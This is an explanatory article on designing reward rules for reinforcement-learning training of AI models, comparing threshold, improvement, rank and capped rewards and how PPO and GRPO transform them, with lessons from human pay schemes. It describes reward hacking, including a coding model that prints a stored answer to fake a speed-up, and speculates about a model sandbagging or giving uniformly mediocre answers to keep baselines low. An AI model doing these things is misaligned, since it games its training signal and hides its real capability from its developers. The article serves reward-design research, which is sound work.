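# Reward-function design for AI training: paying by rank, by threshold, by improvement or up to a cap

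## What a reward rule is, and four ways to pay for a score

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring kinds of output become more common. Developers of language models apply it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides that late stage into instruction tuning, tuning on human preferences, and the newest method, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

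Designing a reward function involves choosing what to measure and choosing a reward rule, the function that turns the measurement into the number the training algorithm receives for each output. A coding model that makes a program 30% faster could receive 0.3 for the improvement, a flat 1 for passing a 20% threshold, or a fraction that depends on how many other attempts it beat. These three rewards can train rather different models, even though the measurement is the same.

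### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. In each round of training, the policy generates one or more outputs for a prompt. A checker gives each output a raw score, such as the number of tests passed or the running time, and the reward rule converts that score into a reward. The training algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely, and the next round starts from the changed policy.

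For any output, calculus gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make that output more probable. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) writes out the basic form of the method, in which the algorithm multiplies this direction by the output's reward and averages the results over the outputs it has drawn. The size of a reward therefore matters, as well as its rank. For the same output, a reward of 2 contributes twice as much to the parameter change as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 contributes nothing, and a negative reward moves the parameters to make the output less probable. On average, the combined change is in the direction that raises the policy's average reward fastest.

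Most algorithms in use first subtract the expected reward from the actual reward. The difference is called the advantage. If a policy usually gets a reward of 0.8 on a prompt, an output that gets 0.7 has a negative advantage and should become rarer, even though its reward is positive. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), usually takes its expectation from a critic, a second model that learns to predict the reward still to come. PPO also clips its updates, so once an update has moved an action's probability far enough in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. This guards against a single large update wrecking the policy.

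A critic takes a lot of compute because in common implementations it is about as large as the policy itself, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, has no critic and instead uses the average reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt as the expectation. Open-source developers largely gave up critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, as Wei and colleagues recount, though interest in critics has since returned. In their own comparison of more than 1,200 training runs, PPO generally did better when each update used few outputs, and GRPO often matched or beat it when each update used many. Both algorithms take the reward as given, so a designer still has to choose a reward rule.

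### Where the raw score comes from

Some tasks allow a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the output against unit tests or an answer key. Such a check is objective but narrow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with an invented derivation the same reward as sound reasoning.

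When no program can check the output, developers train a reward model. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people or another AI system which is better, and fit a model that gives every answer a score. In the usual setup, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores determines how likely a judge is to prefer one of them. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of about 2.2 means a 90% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) notes that, because only the gaps matter, adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the data. A score of 3 may therefore be excellent on one prompt and mediocre on the next, which makes it hard to set one threshold for all prompts.

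A reward model is at best a stand-in for what people want, in Lambert's account, and hard optimization against it tends to go wrong. A common restraint is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The algorithm then maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence of the policy from a reference model)

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training and β sets how much drift costs. A large β keeps the policy close to its earlier habits. A small β lets it go wherever the reward is highest.

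### True goal, raw score and reward

The true goal is what the designer wants, and usually nobody can measure it in full. The raw score is a measurement used in its place, and the reward rule converts that score into the reward. The score may misrepresent the goal, and the rule may introduce a separate error by misrepresenting the score.

Even specialists get this wrong on small problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to train an agent in a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the true goal was to spend as many of 200 time steps as possible without hunger. Each expert chose a reward for each combination of hungry or fed, thirsty or not. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's reward departed significantly from what the expert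 intended. Some errors arose because experts graded each situation by how good it looked, while the algorithm adds up reward over the whole run. For example, an expert might reward the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, since drinking is a step towards eating. If that reward is as large as the one for being fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the score or the rule, without achieving the true goal. "Specification gaming", "reward gaming" and "reward overoptimization" mean the same thing or something closely related.

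The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent learned to steer into an isolated lagoon and circle there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and traveled the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

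The true goal was winning the race, the raw score was the game's points, and the reward was those points, unchanged. DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps along the way, which changed what the best policy was. The fault lay in the score, because any rule that gives higher rewards for higher scores would still have put the lagoon first, even if it changed the gap between the lagoon's reward and the reward for finishing the race.

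*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when reward hacking is possible. A true reward and its proxy are a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the rooms equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, no such switch exists.

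A small change in the true goal can create a reversal. Suppose the proxy pays 1 for every room, and the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. Again, there is no reversal. But if the kitchen's value rises to 3, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic and bedroom than by cleaning the kitchen (2 against 1), although the owner would rather have the kitchen clean (3 against 2.5).

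The main theorem is that, when the set of policies includes every randomised one, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so expresses no preference. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is strict, because a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even though training may never come near that pair. Designers therefore can't expect a proxy to be simpler than the goal and still safe under unlimited optimization, but the theorem doesn't establish how much damage a given proxy will do in practice.

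### Four rules and one example

Write s for an output's raw score, with higher meaning better, and R for its reward.

- **Fixed bar:** R = 1 if s ≥ b, otherwise R = 0, where b is the bar.
- **Improvement:** R = s − m, where m is the score of a baseline, such as an existing program.
- **Rank:** R = (rivals with a lower score) ÷ (all rivals), where the rivals are the other outputs in the comparison.
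- **Cap:** R = the smaller of r and c, where r is the reward that some other rule would have paid and c is the cap.

A cap needs another rule to work on. The others stand alone, though designers can combine them too.

Suppose a coding model has to speed up an existing program. The raw score is the old running time divided by the new one, so the existing program scores 1.0 and serves as the baseline. The model makes four attempts. The first is slower than the original and scores 0.9. The next two are real improvements and score 1.1 and 1.3. The fourth is a hack that scores 40 by printing a stored answer and skipping the computation. With a threshold of 1.2 and a cap of 1, the rewards are as follows.

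| Raw score | Fixed bar at 1.2 | Improvement over 1.0 | Rank | Improvement, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.3 |
| 40 (hack) | 1 | 39 | 1 | 1 |

The hack gets the highest reward in every column. None of the rules can detect it, since the only input each rule receives is the score of 40. Under plain improvement, the hack's reward is 130 times that of the best honest attempt. The ratio falls to a little over three under the capped version and to one and a half under rank. With the fixed bar, the hack ties with the honest attempt that scored 1.3.

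The rules also treat the honest attempts differently. The threshold rule gives 1.1 no reward, so a real speed-up counts the same as a slowdown. The rank rule gives 1.1 a reward of 1/3, and would do so even if all four programs were slower than the original, because its formula doesn't use the baseline. It also ignores the margin of victory, so the rank column would not change if the hack had scored 1.4. *InfAlign* (2024) proves this more generally for a close relative of the rank rule, which scores an output by where it falls among the outputs the starting model would produce. The resulting reward always lies between 0 and 1, and any strictly increasing rescaling of the raw score leaves it unchanged.

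### Why the rule matters even when it keeps the order

The four rules can train a policy towards different outputs, even though none of them rewards a lower score more than a higher one. A policy controls how it works, but the resulting score is partly luck. Training maximises the average reward, which depends on the distances between rewards as well as their order. If a policy could control its score directly, the highest score would be best under any rule that rewards higher scores more, and the four rules would train towards the same outputs at different speeds.

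Suppose the coding model can work in two ways. A careful edit always scores 1.3. An ambitious rewrite scores 0.9 nine times in ten and 6.0 one time in ten, with no hacking involved. Under the improvement rule, the careful edit averages 0.3 and the rewrite averages 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 5.0 = 0.41, so training favours the rewrite. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the score, every score keeps its place in the order, but the gaps between high scores shrink. The careful edit then earns 0.26 and the rewrite averages 0.08, so training favours the careful edit. A threshold of 1.2 also favours the careful edit, with averages of 1 and 0.1, and a cap can do the same. The right choice depends on the true goal. Someone who can run many attempts and keep the best will want the rewrite, while someone who must use the first result will want the careful edit.

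Skalse and colleagues give a similar example in their paper on hackability. The true reward follows a bell curve over positions, and the proxy is a step function that looks like a rough simplification of it. An agent can stay where it is or take a fifty-fifty gamble between two other positions. The gamble has the higher average true reward, but staying scores higher on the proxy. A pass mark is also a step function, so a designer who replaces a graded score with one introduces the same kind of mismatch.

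Reshaping the reward scale has changed behaviour in real training runs. DQN, an early algorithm for learning Atari games, clipped each game's rewards to a narrow range so that one set of training parameters would work across many games. In Ms. Pac-Man a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but clipping removed the difference. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that an agent trained with clipping valued ghosts no more than pellets. An agent trained on unclipped rewards, with a method called Pop-Art that rescales the learning targets, learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Flattening the large rewards hurt performance here because they reflected better play, but it helps in the coding example, where the one large reward comes from a hack.

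If every reward R becomes a × R + k, with a positive, the policy with the highest average reward stays the same. A designer can therefore use rewards of 10 and 5 instead of the 1 and 0 in the formula for a fixed bar without changing the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that no other change of scale preserves all choices between gambles. The constant k must be the same for every output. A bonus for each step of a task can change the best policy if some attempts take more steps than others, because it rewards taking longer.

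These guarantees cover the best policy, which training does not always reach. Booth and colleagues compared thousands of reward functions on their grid world and found that those that worked well with one learning algorithm, learning rate or discount on future reward often did not work well with another. Multiplying the rewards also changes the size of the updates, unless the algorithm divides the rewards by their spread, which cancels the multiplier.

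A KL penalty removes part of the guarantee. With the penalty, the ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by e^(R/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every term by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. Multiplying every reward by 2 has the same effect as halving β, which weakens the penalty and moves the policy further from the reference model.

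When the formula is applied to the four attempts with β = 1, the factor by which training raises the hack's odds relative to the honest 1.3 depends heavily on the rule. The fixed bar gives a factor of 1, which leaves their relative odds unchanged. Rank gives about 1.4, and capped improvement gives about 2. Plain improvement gives e^38.7, or roughly 6 followed by sixteen zeros, so a hack that the reference model would almost never produce becomes nearly the only thing the trained policy produces.

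A stronger penalty does not fix this. Setting β to 39 lowers the hack's factor to 2.7, but the honest 1.3 then gains only about 1% on the slower 0.9, so the policy learns almost nothing from real differences in speed. Reward models can create the same problem without an outlier. In an example from the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, judges prefer one answer to a reference answer 99% of the time and a second answer to the same reference 99.9% of the time. With raw Bradley–Terry scores and β = 1, training multiplies the second answer's odds against the first by ten, although a person would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably cannot measure it reliably. Flattening the top of the scale reduces the factor to 1.01.

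## Predict how a rule will be gamed from how people respond to pay

Employers have long paid people by quota, by rank, by improvement on last year's result and up to a maximum, and economists have studied how people respond. Their findings give the designer of a reward rule a list of failures to look for before training starts. Each needs a check that it carries over, because people plan ahead, get tired and dislike risk, and a policy in training may do none of these.

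### A fixed bar draws effort to the cases near it

A fixed threshold rewards effort only when it turns a fail into a pass. Suppose a teacher has time to give one pupil extra lessons. The lessons would raise a borderline pupil's chance of passing from 45% to 60%, a weak pupil's from 1% to 3% and a strong pupil's from 97% to 99%. If the school is judged by how many pupils pass, helping the borderline pupil is worth over seven times as much to it as helping either of the others, even if all three would learn the same amount.

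Chicago's schools fit this prediction. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) studied fifth graders' test scores after officials began to judge schools by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. Pupils in the middle of the range improved, but the weakest scored no higher in maths or reading, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the level of the standard determines which pupils get teachers' time, though they infer this from the scores.

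A threshold with a deadline also affects timing. Salespeople and executives often have contracts that pay extra once the year's revenue passes some level. Someone just short of that level gains by pulling next year's orders into this year, and someone already past it may gain by holding orders back. In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, Oyer (1998) found that manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year and lower at the beginning than in the middle, after accounting for calendar seasonality. Prices also varied over the fiscal year. But people may also work harder as a deadline approaches, and company totals don't cleanly separate extra work from orders pulled forward.

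*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) examines records of individual deals at a software vendor whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more. Each step in the rate creates an incentive similar to that of a strict pass mark. Suppose the rate is 2% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. Four deals of $500,000, closed one per quarter, earn the salesperson $40,000 over the year. The same four deals closed in a single quarter earn $120,000. The salesperson has good reason to offer a customer a discount for signing in the same quarter as the others, and the employer bears most of the cost.

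*The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes Larkin's analysis of close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin worked out what the salesperson would have earned if the deal had closed a quarter earlier or later. Salespeople cut prices significantly more in quarters when closing was to their financial advantage, and the mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of revenue. This is a gross cost, and Kwak points out that the same plan may also make salespeople work harder, which could more than make up for it.

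### A cap gives people a reason to save the surplus

Once a person reaches the cap, further results earn nothing, so anyone who can save them for a later period has a reason to do so. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, looked for this among company managers. A typical bonus plan paid a percentage of profit above a floor, and some plans also had a cap. Managers could move profit between years through accruals, the accounting adjustments that separate reported profit from cash received. For example, a manager can delay a delivery at the end of the year or change the depreciation method. Healy assumes that these adjustments cancel out over the manager's time at the company, so profit added in one year has to be taken from another year.

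Suppose a plan has a floor of $100 million and a cap that takes effect at $200 million, and the manager can shift up to $20 million either way. Healy's theory predicts the following reports.

| Profit before adjustment ($ million) | Reported profit ($ million) | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | The floor is out of reach, so the manager saves profit for next year |
| 130 | 150 | Each extra dollar raises this year's bonus |
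| 190 | 200 | Extra profit raises the bonus only up to the cap |
| 240 | 220 | Profit above the cap earns no bonus this year |

When profit is close to the floor, as it is at $95 million, the manager's choice depends on next year's prospects and on how much they prefer money now.

Healy tested the theory on 94 of the 250 largest US industrial companies, 30 of which had both a floor and a cap. The direction of accruals fitted the predictions, but accruals are a rough measure of manipulation because accounting standards require some of them. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that a 1995 attempt could not reproduce all of Healy's findings and that another found managers smoothing profits, the opposite of what he had reported. The formula creates the incentive, but the evidence that managers act on it is weaker than the evidence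 on sales deadlines.

### Pay for improvement can punish good work

A worker paid for beating a baseline has to consider how the next baseline will be set. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed a firm whose planners set future targets partly from its current performance, so a better result increases its reward now but also makes later targets harder to meet.

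A simple version shows how large the effect can be. A manager earns b for each unit of output above the target. Each year the planner moves the target a fraction f of the way towards the latest result, and the manager values a dollar next year at d dollars now. If f is 0.5, one extra unit this year raises next year's target by 0.5, the following year's by 0.25, and so on. Each increase reduces a later bonus. Adding up all the years, the extra unit is worth

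b × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − d + d × f)

With d at 0.9 and f at 0.5, this comes to 0.18b, so the ratchet removes 82% of the incentive. If the planner adopts the latest result as the new target, f is 1 and only 0.1b is left.

Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, notes that the problem was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning, where a factory that met or exceeded its plan faced higher targets in later years. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, produced the ratchet effect in an experiment where participants played firms and workers over several periods, and the firms didn't know what the workers could do. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated the effect, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

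An employer can also base each worker's target on other people's results, as pay by rank does, so that a good year doesn't raise the worker's own target.

### Rank cancels shared luck and rewards a rival's failure

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) sets out the standard model of pay by rank. In its simplest form, two equally able workers compete for a larger and a smaller prize, which the employer fixes in advance. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and the worker with the higher output wins the larger prize, however small the margin.

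An extra unit of output helps a worker only if it changes who wins. Suppose the difference in luck between the two is equally likely to be anything from −50 to +50 units. If both work equally hard, one more unit from either raises that worker's chance of winning by 1 in 100. Each worker then adds effort until

(larger prize − smaller prize) × 1/100 = the cost of producing one more unit

The 1/100 is the probability density of the luck difference at zero, which is roughly how likely a near-tie is. If a unit is worth $20 to the employer, workers should keep producing until the next unit costs them $20 of effort, which requires a prize gap of $2,000. If luck ranges twice as widely, near-ties are half as likely and the gap has to be $4,000. With the right gap, workers who are indifferent to risk put in the same efficient effort as they would if they were paid by output.

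The workers need to be well matched. If one is ahead by more than 50 units, luck can't close the difference and neither gains from a little more effort. Lazear and Rosen show that an employer who knows the workers' abilities in advance can solve this with handicaps.

Paying by rank also protects workers from luck that affects everyone. If a recession cuts both workers' output by 30 units, the same worker still wins, whereas under a fixed threshold both could lose their bonus. But ranking makes each worker's pay depend on the rival's luck too. With two workers, the difference in output has twice the variance of individual luck, while a single output has the variance of individual luck plus that of shared luck. Comparing the workers therefore reduces noise only if shared luck varies more than individual luck.

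The same prize gap can reward harmful behaviour:

- **Sabotage:** Spoiling one unit of the rival's output also raises the chance of winning by 1 in 100, so it is worth the same $20 as producing one. Pay by output offers nothing for it.
- **Collusion:** If both workers slacken equally, each still has an even chance of the larger prize and saves the effort. Either could gain by breaking the agreement, so it holds best when they can watch each other.
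- **Risk-taking:** Suppose a rival is certain to score 10. A safe method scores 9 and a wild one scores 12 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The wild method cuts the average from 9 to 1.2, but it raises the chance of winning from nothing to 10%.

These predictions come from the pay formula, and how common each behavior is will depend on what workers can see and do. The third prediction also depends on who gets the prizes. If everyone except the lowest-ranked worker gets one, a worker in the middle has reason to play safe.

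The case for paying by rank is clearest where the score is easy to corrupt. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) proposes paying teachers by their pupils' ranks among pupils who started at a similar level. Every pupil can move up or down a ranking, so teachers have a reason to help even those far from any pass mark. Because the scheme uses only the order of the scores, officials can set a completely new test each time without putting the results on a common scale. Teachers then gain nothing by drilling pupils for a particular version of the test, and nobody can raise their pay by tampering with the scale.

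A randomised trial supports the proposal. In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016) assigned teachers in 216 schools in western China to pay based on their class's average score, its average gain over the year or its pupils' percentiles. Pay for percentile outperformed both simpler schemes, with gains spread broadly across each class. The trial didn't test pay by pass mark, so it doesn't directly compare rank with a fixed threshold.

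### Linear pay removes the steps but leaves the blind spots

Much of the gaming under thresholds and caps depends on workers knowing how their year is going. Suppose a salesperson gets $12,000 for making 12 sales in a year. In December, someone with 5 sales has no reason to try and someone with 12 has no reason to continue, but someone with 11 would earn the whole $12,000 from the next sale. If each sale paid $1,000 instead, all three would have the same incentive.

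Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, prove this intuition in a model where a worker acts many times during a contract and can adjust after each result. The employer's best contract pays a fixed amount each time a given kind of observable event occurs. If the employer sees only totals such as revenue or profit, the best pay is a straight-line function of those totals. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this partly to the many ways such a worker can exploit a more complicated formula.

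The theorem needs the worker to have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a given gamble is equally unattractive however much the worker has already earned. Otherwise a lucky start would change how the worker responds to the rest of the contract. The job also has to stay the same throughout. Under a common version with normally distributed luck, and a cost of effort that rises with its square, the best share of each extra dollar of output to give the worker is

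1 ÷ (1 + r × c × v)

where r measures dislike of risk, c how steeply effort becomes costly, and v the variance of luck. A worker who doesn't mind risk should keep the whole dollar. If r × c × v is 1, the best share is half, because a larger one would expose the worker to more risk than the extra effort is worth.

A linear pay rule still pays only for what the employer measures. *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention between several tasks. The main case assumes that the worker's burden depends only on total attention, so attention to one task takes away from another. The worker then puts everything into the task with the highest rate of pay. If the employer wants two tasks done, the rates have to be equal. When one of them can't be measured, its rate is zero, so the other's must be zero too, which leaves a flat salary.

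That conclusion depends on the unmeasured task being important, and on people doing some work without incentive pay. It also weakens if effort on one task doesn't make the other harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. They also describe a production worker on piece rates who neglects the machine. If the employer can give the job of maintaining the machine to someone else, it can keep the piece rate, so dividing up the work is sometimes better than changing the pay.

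### Which predictions carry over to a trained model

These studies are about people, so a designer has to rework each prediction based on how training works. A salesperson can read a commission plan and find the best trick on the first day, but a policy has to produce a trick before an update can make it more common. This difference affects every prediction, so gaming that needs unusual behaviour may appear late in training, or never, although a model that reasons about the scoring in its output may find the trick quickly.

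Training with a fixed bar also neglects cases far from it, because of arithmetic rather than a teacher's choice of whom to help. If a policy passes a task one time in a hundred, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no pass. Every attempt in such a group gets the same reward, so comparing them gives GRPO no learning signal. The same happens when nearly every attempt passes. At a pass rate of one half, fewer than 1% of groups are all passes or all failures. The neglect may be less severe than in a school, because all tasks share the model's weights and learning on one can improve performance on another.

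Models also coast after passing a fixed threshold, but less than people do. A model doesn't get tired, but it gets no more reward for improving once it passes. Penalties for long outputs or for drifting from the reference model can discourage improvement, as effort does for people. Under the KL-penalty formula, with a pass reward of 1 and a β of 0.5, the ratio of outputs just above the threshold to those just below it becomes 7.4 times what it was in the reference model. Bunching above the threshold in the training logs is therefore a reason to read the outputs, but learning without gaming produces it too.

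The way people shift results between pay periods has no counterpart across standard training updates. Each update uses the reward for the outputs just scored and has no term for their effect on later targets. This is equivalent to setting d to 0 in the ratchet formula, so an extra unit keeps its full value of b. A policy trained against its own past record therefore has no built-in incentive to hold back, even though the same output earns less as the record improves.

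The answer changes if a single training episode contains several scored rounds, because training then maximises the total over the episode. By trial and error, and without understanding the scheme, a policy can learn to save surplus work for the next round, as Healy's managers did with profit. It can also learn to go slowly in early rounds if good results there raise later targets. Both predictions are deduced from the training objective and still need testing in training runs.

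Rank rewards cancel shared luck in AI training as they do in pay, because all attempts in a group face the same prompt and its difficulty affects them alike. Risk-taking carries over too, because a gamble can raise a policy's average reward. Suppose sixteen attempts all score 9 and share a single prize of 1, so each gets about 0.06. Switching one of them to the wild method, with its one-in-ten chance of 12, would raise its average reward to 0.1. In a group of eight, each share is 0.125, so the same switch would lower the average reward.

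Attempts that run separately can't sabotage each other, but agents that share files or a machine might be able to. Ordinary collusion should be unstable, because each attempt receives credit for its own reward and one that holds back ranks lower. Losers also don't become discouraged as they can in a human tournament, because all attempts share the same weights and the winner's update changes the policy behind every later attempt.

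The argument for linear pay applies only partly to AI training. Standard training maximizes the average reward regardless of its spread, so the reason for giving risk-averse workers a smaller share disappears. Agents can still adjust their behavior midway through long tasks if the policy can see its running score. An agent one test short of a pass mark can learn to take different risks from an agent ten tests short. The argument also assumes normally distributed luck, which poorly describes a coding score that a hack can raise from 1.3 to 40.

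The many-tasks result applies most clearly when a policy has a limited number of words or tool calls, because those it uses on a measured quality are unavailable for an unmeasured one. Without such a limit, the unmeasured quality may get better or worse, depending on which outputs score well. For example, a coding model rewarded for speed might write simpler programs, or programs that nobody can maintain.

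Strategic behaviour across training updates is conjecture. A capable model that reasons about its training might hold back to keep a moving baseline low. It might also give the same mediocre answer in every attempt, so that a rank rule has no differences to reward. Because the attempts come from the same weights, they could reach the same decision without communicating. Training works against either strategy as long as some attempts do better and receive more reward, but that pressure disappears if every attempt holds back equally. To keep this up, the model would have to know or guess the reward rule, act on consequences beyond the current reward, and do so consistently across samples.

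## Check what the training algorithm does to the reward

The training algorithm converts the designer's rewards into advantages, and the policy learns from those. This conversion can cancel part of the reward rule or enlarge differences that the designer meant to be small, so the designer has to choose the reward rule and the advantage formula together.

### What GRPO cancels

For a group of G outputs to the same prompt, GRPO gives output i the advantage

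A_i = (R_i − μ) ÷ σ

where R_i is the output's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the group's rewards spread around the mean. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

If a designer replaces every reward R with a × R + k, where a is positive, the mean becomes aμ + k and the standard deviation becomes aσ. In the advantage formula, k cancels in the numerator and a cancels between the numerator and denominator, so every advantage stays the same. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note this invariance in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*. It is stronger than the invariance of the best policy, because a and k can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any update.

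Rewards of 1 for passing and 0 for failing therefore train the model exactly as rewards of 1 and −100 would. The improvement rule subtracts the same baseline m from every attempt at a prompt, so the baseline cancels out and GRPO trains as if the raw score were the reward. Even if all four attempts are slower than the existing program, the fastest one still gets a positive advantage. The baseline affects training only if the rule treats scores above and below it differently, for example by giving zero reward to every score below it.

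The four attempts at speeding up a program get these advantages:

| Raw score | Fixed bar at 1.2 | Improvement over 1.0 | Rank | Improvement, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.59 | −1.34 | −1.03 |
| 1.1 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 1.3 | 1 | −0.57 | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| 40 (hack) | 1 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 1.63 |

All four rules make the hack more likely. The threshold and rank rules also make the honest attempt that scored 1.3 more likely, but both improvement rules make it less likely, because the hack raises the group's mean reward above that attempt's 0.3. Under the capped rule, the mean is 0.325, only slightly above the honest attempt's reward.

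The cap cuts the hack's reward from 39 to 1 but lowers its advantage by only 6%. Dividing by σ already limits outliers, since no advantage in a group of G attempts can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four attempts and 2.65 for eight. A hack that scored 4,000 would get almost the same advantage as one that scored 40. The cap makes more difference to the honest attempts. Without it, the hack inflates σ so much that the advantages of the attempts that scored 0.9 and 1.3 differ by only 0.02, compared with 0.96 when the cap is applied.

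Limiting each advantage doesn't stop a hack from taking over. Under the uncapped rule, once half the attempts are hacks, each hack gets an advantage of about 1 and each honest attempt gets about −1. When three of the four are hacks, the honest attempt gets −1.73.

### Why near-identical scores produce large advantages

Write d_i for the direction in which to move the parameters to make output i more probable. The update from one prompt is the average of A_i × d_i over the group. Every output in the group has the same σ, so it can move outside the average:

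update = (1 ÷ σ) × the average of (R_i − μ) × d_i

The average on the right is the update the algorithm would make if it only subtracted the mean. Dividing by σ multiplies that whole update by 1/σ, so a prompt gets more weight when its rewards are closer together.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 with a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The quality gap is ten times larger in the first group, but both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 because each reward's difference from the group mean is divided by the group's standard deviation, σ. In the second group, this multiplies the differences by 1/σ, or about 24.

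The training algorithm also amplifies measurement noise. Suppose the coding model submits the same program four times, and small timing errors give scores of 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01. Under the improvement rule the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the copy that scored 1.01 is reinforced more strongly than the hack would be under the rank rule. A fixed threshold of 1.2 would give all four the same reward and produce no update.

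Reward models add more noise of this kind. Yang, Cheng and colleagues point out in *GRRM* (2026) that if a reward model puts two translations in the wrong order, GRPO pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Judges often make this mistake when they score each translation alone. Across several benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56% of pairs correctly when it scored translations separately and 70% when it saw the whole group.

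With pass/fail rewards, the effect is much smaller. If k of the G outputs pass, σ is √(k × (G − k)) ÷ G. In a group of eight, 1/σ is 2 when four pass and 3.02 when one or seven pass, so the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most about 1.5. In a real run with groups of eight, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports an average 1/σ of 2.84 for hard prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, excluding groups that gave no signal.

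However, the most lopsided groups are common. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) counts them, also with groups of eight. Of the groups with both passes and failures, 37% were split seven to one at training step 1 and 43% at step 60.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate it for pass/fail rewards. If the policy passes a prompt with probability p and groups are large, GRPO weights a small gain in p in proportion to 1 ÷ √(p × (1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. GRPO then maximises the average of 2 × arcsin(√p) over prompts, whereas subtracting only the mean maximises the average pass rate.

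Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems with known pass rates for one model. Problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% received 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. With groups of eight, the shares were closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%, because many groups on such problems contain only passes or only failures. In a simulation with a separate one-parameter policy for each of 6,000 prompts, the hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with only the mean subtracted. A designer who cares most about hard problems may want this bias. But the simulated prompts share no parameters, so we can't tell from this result whether progress on hard problems would make a language model worse elsewhere.

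### Small groups can reverse the designer's preference

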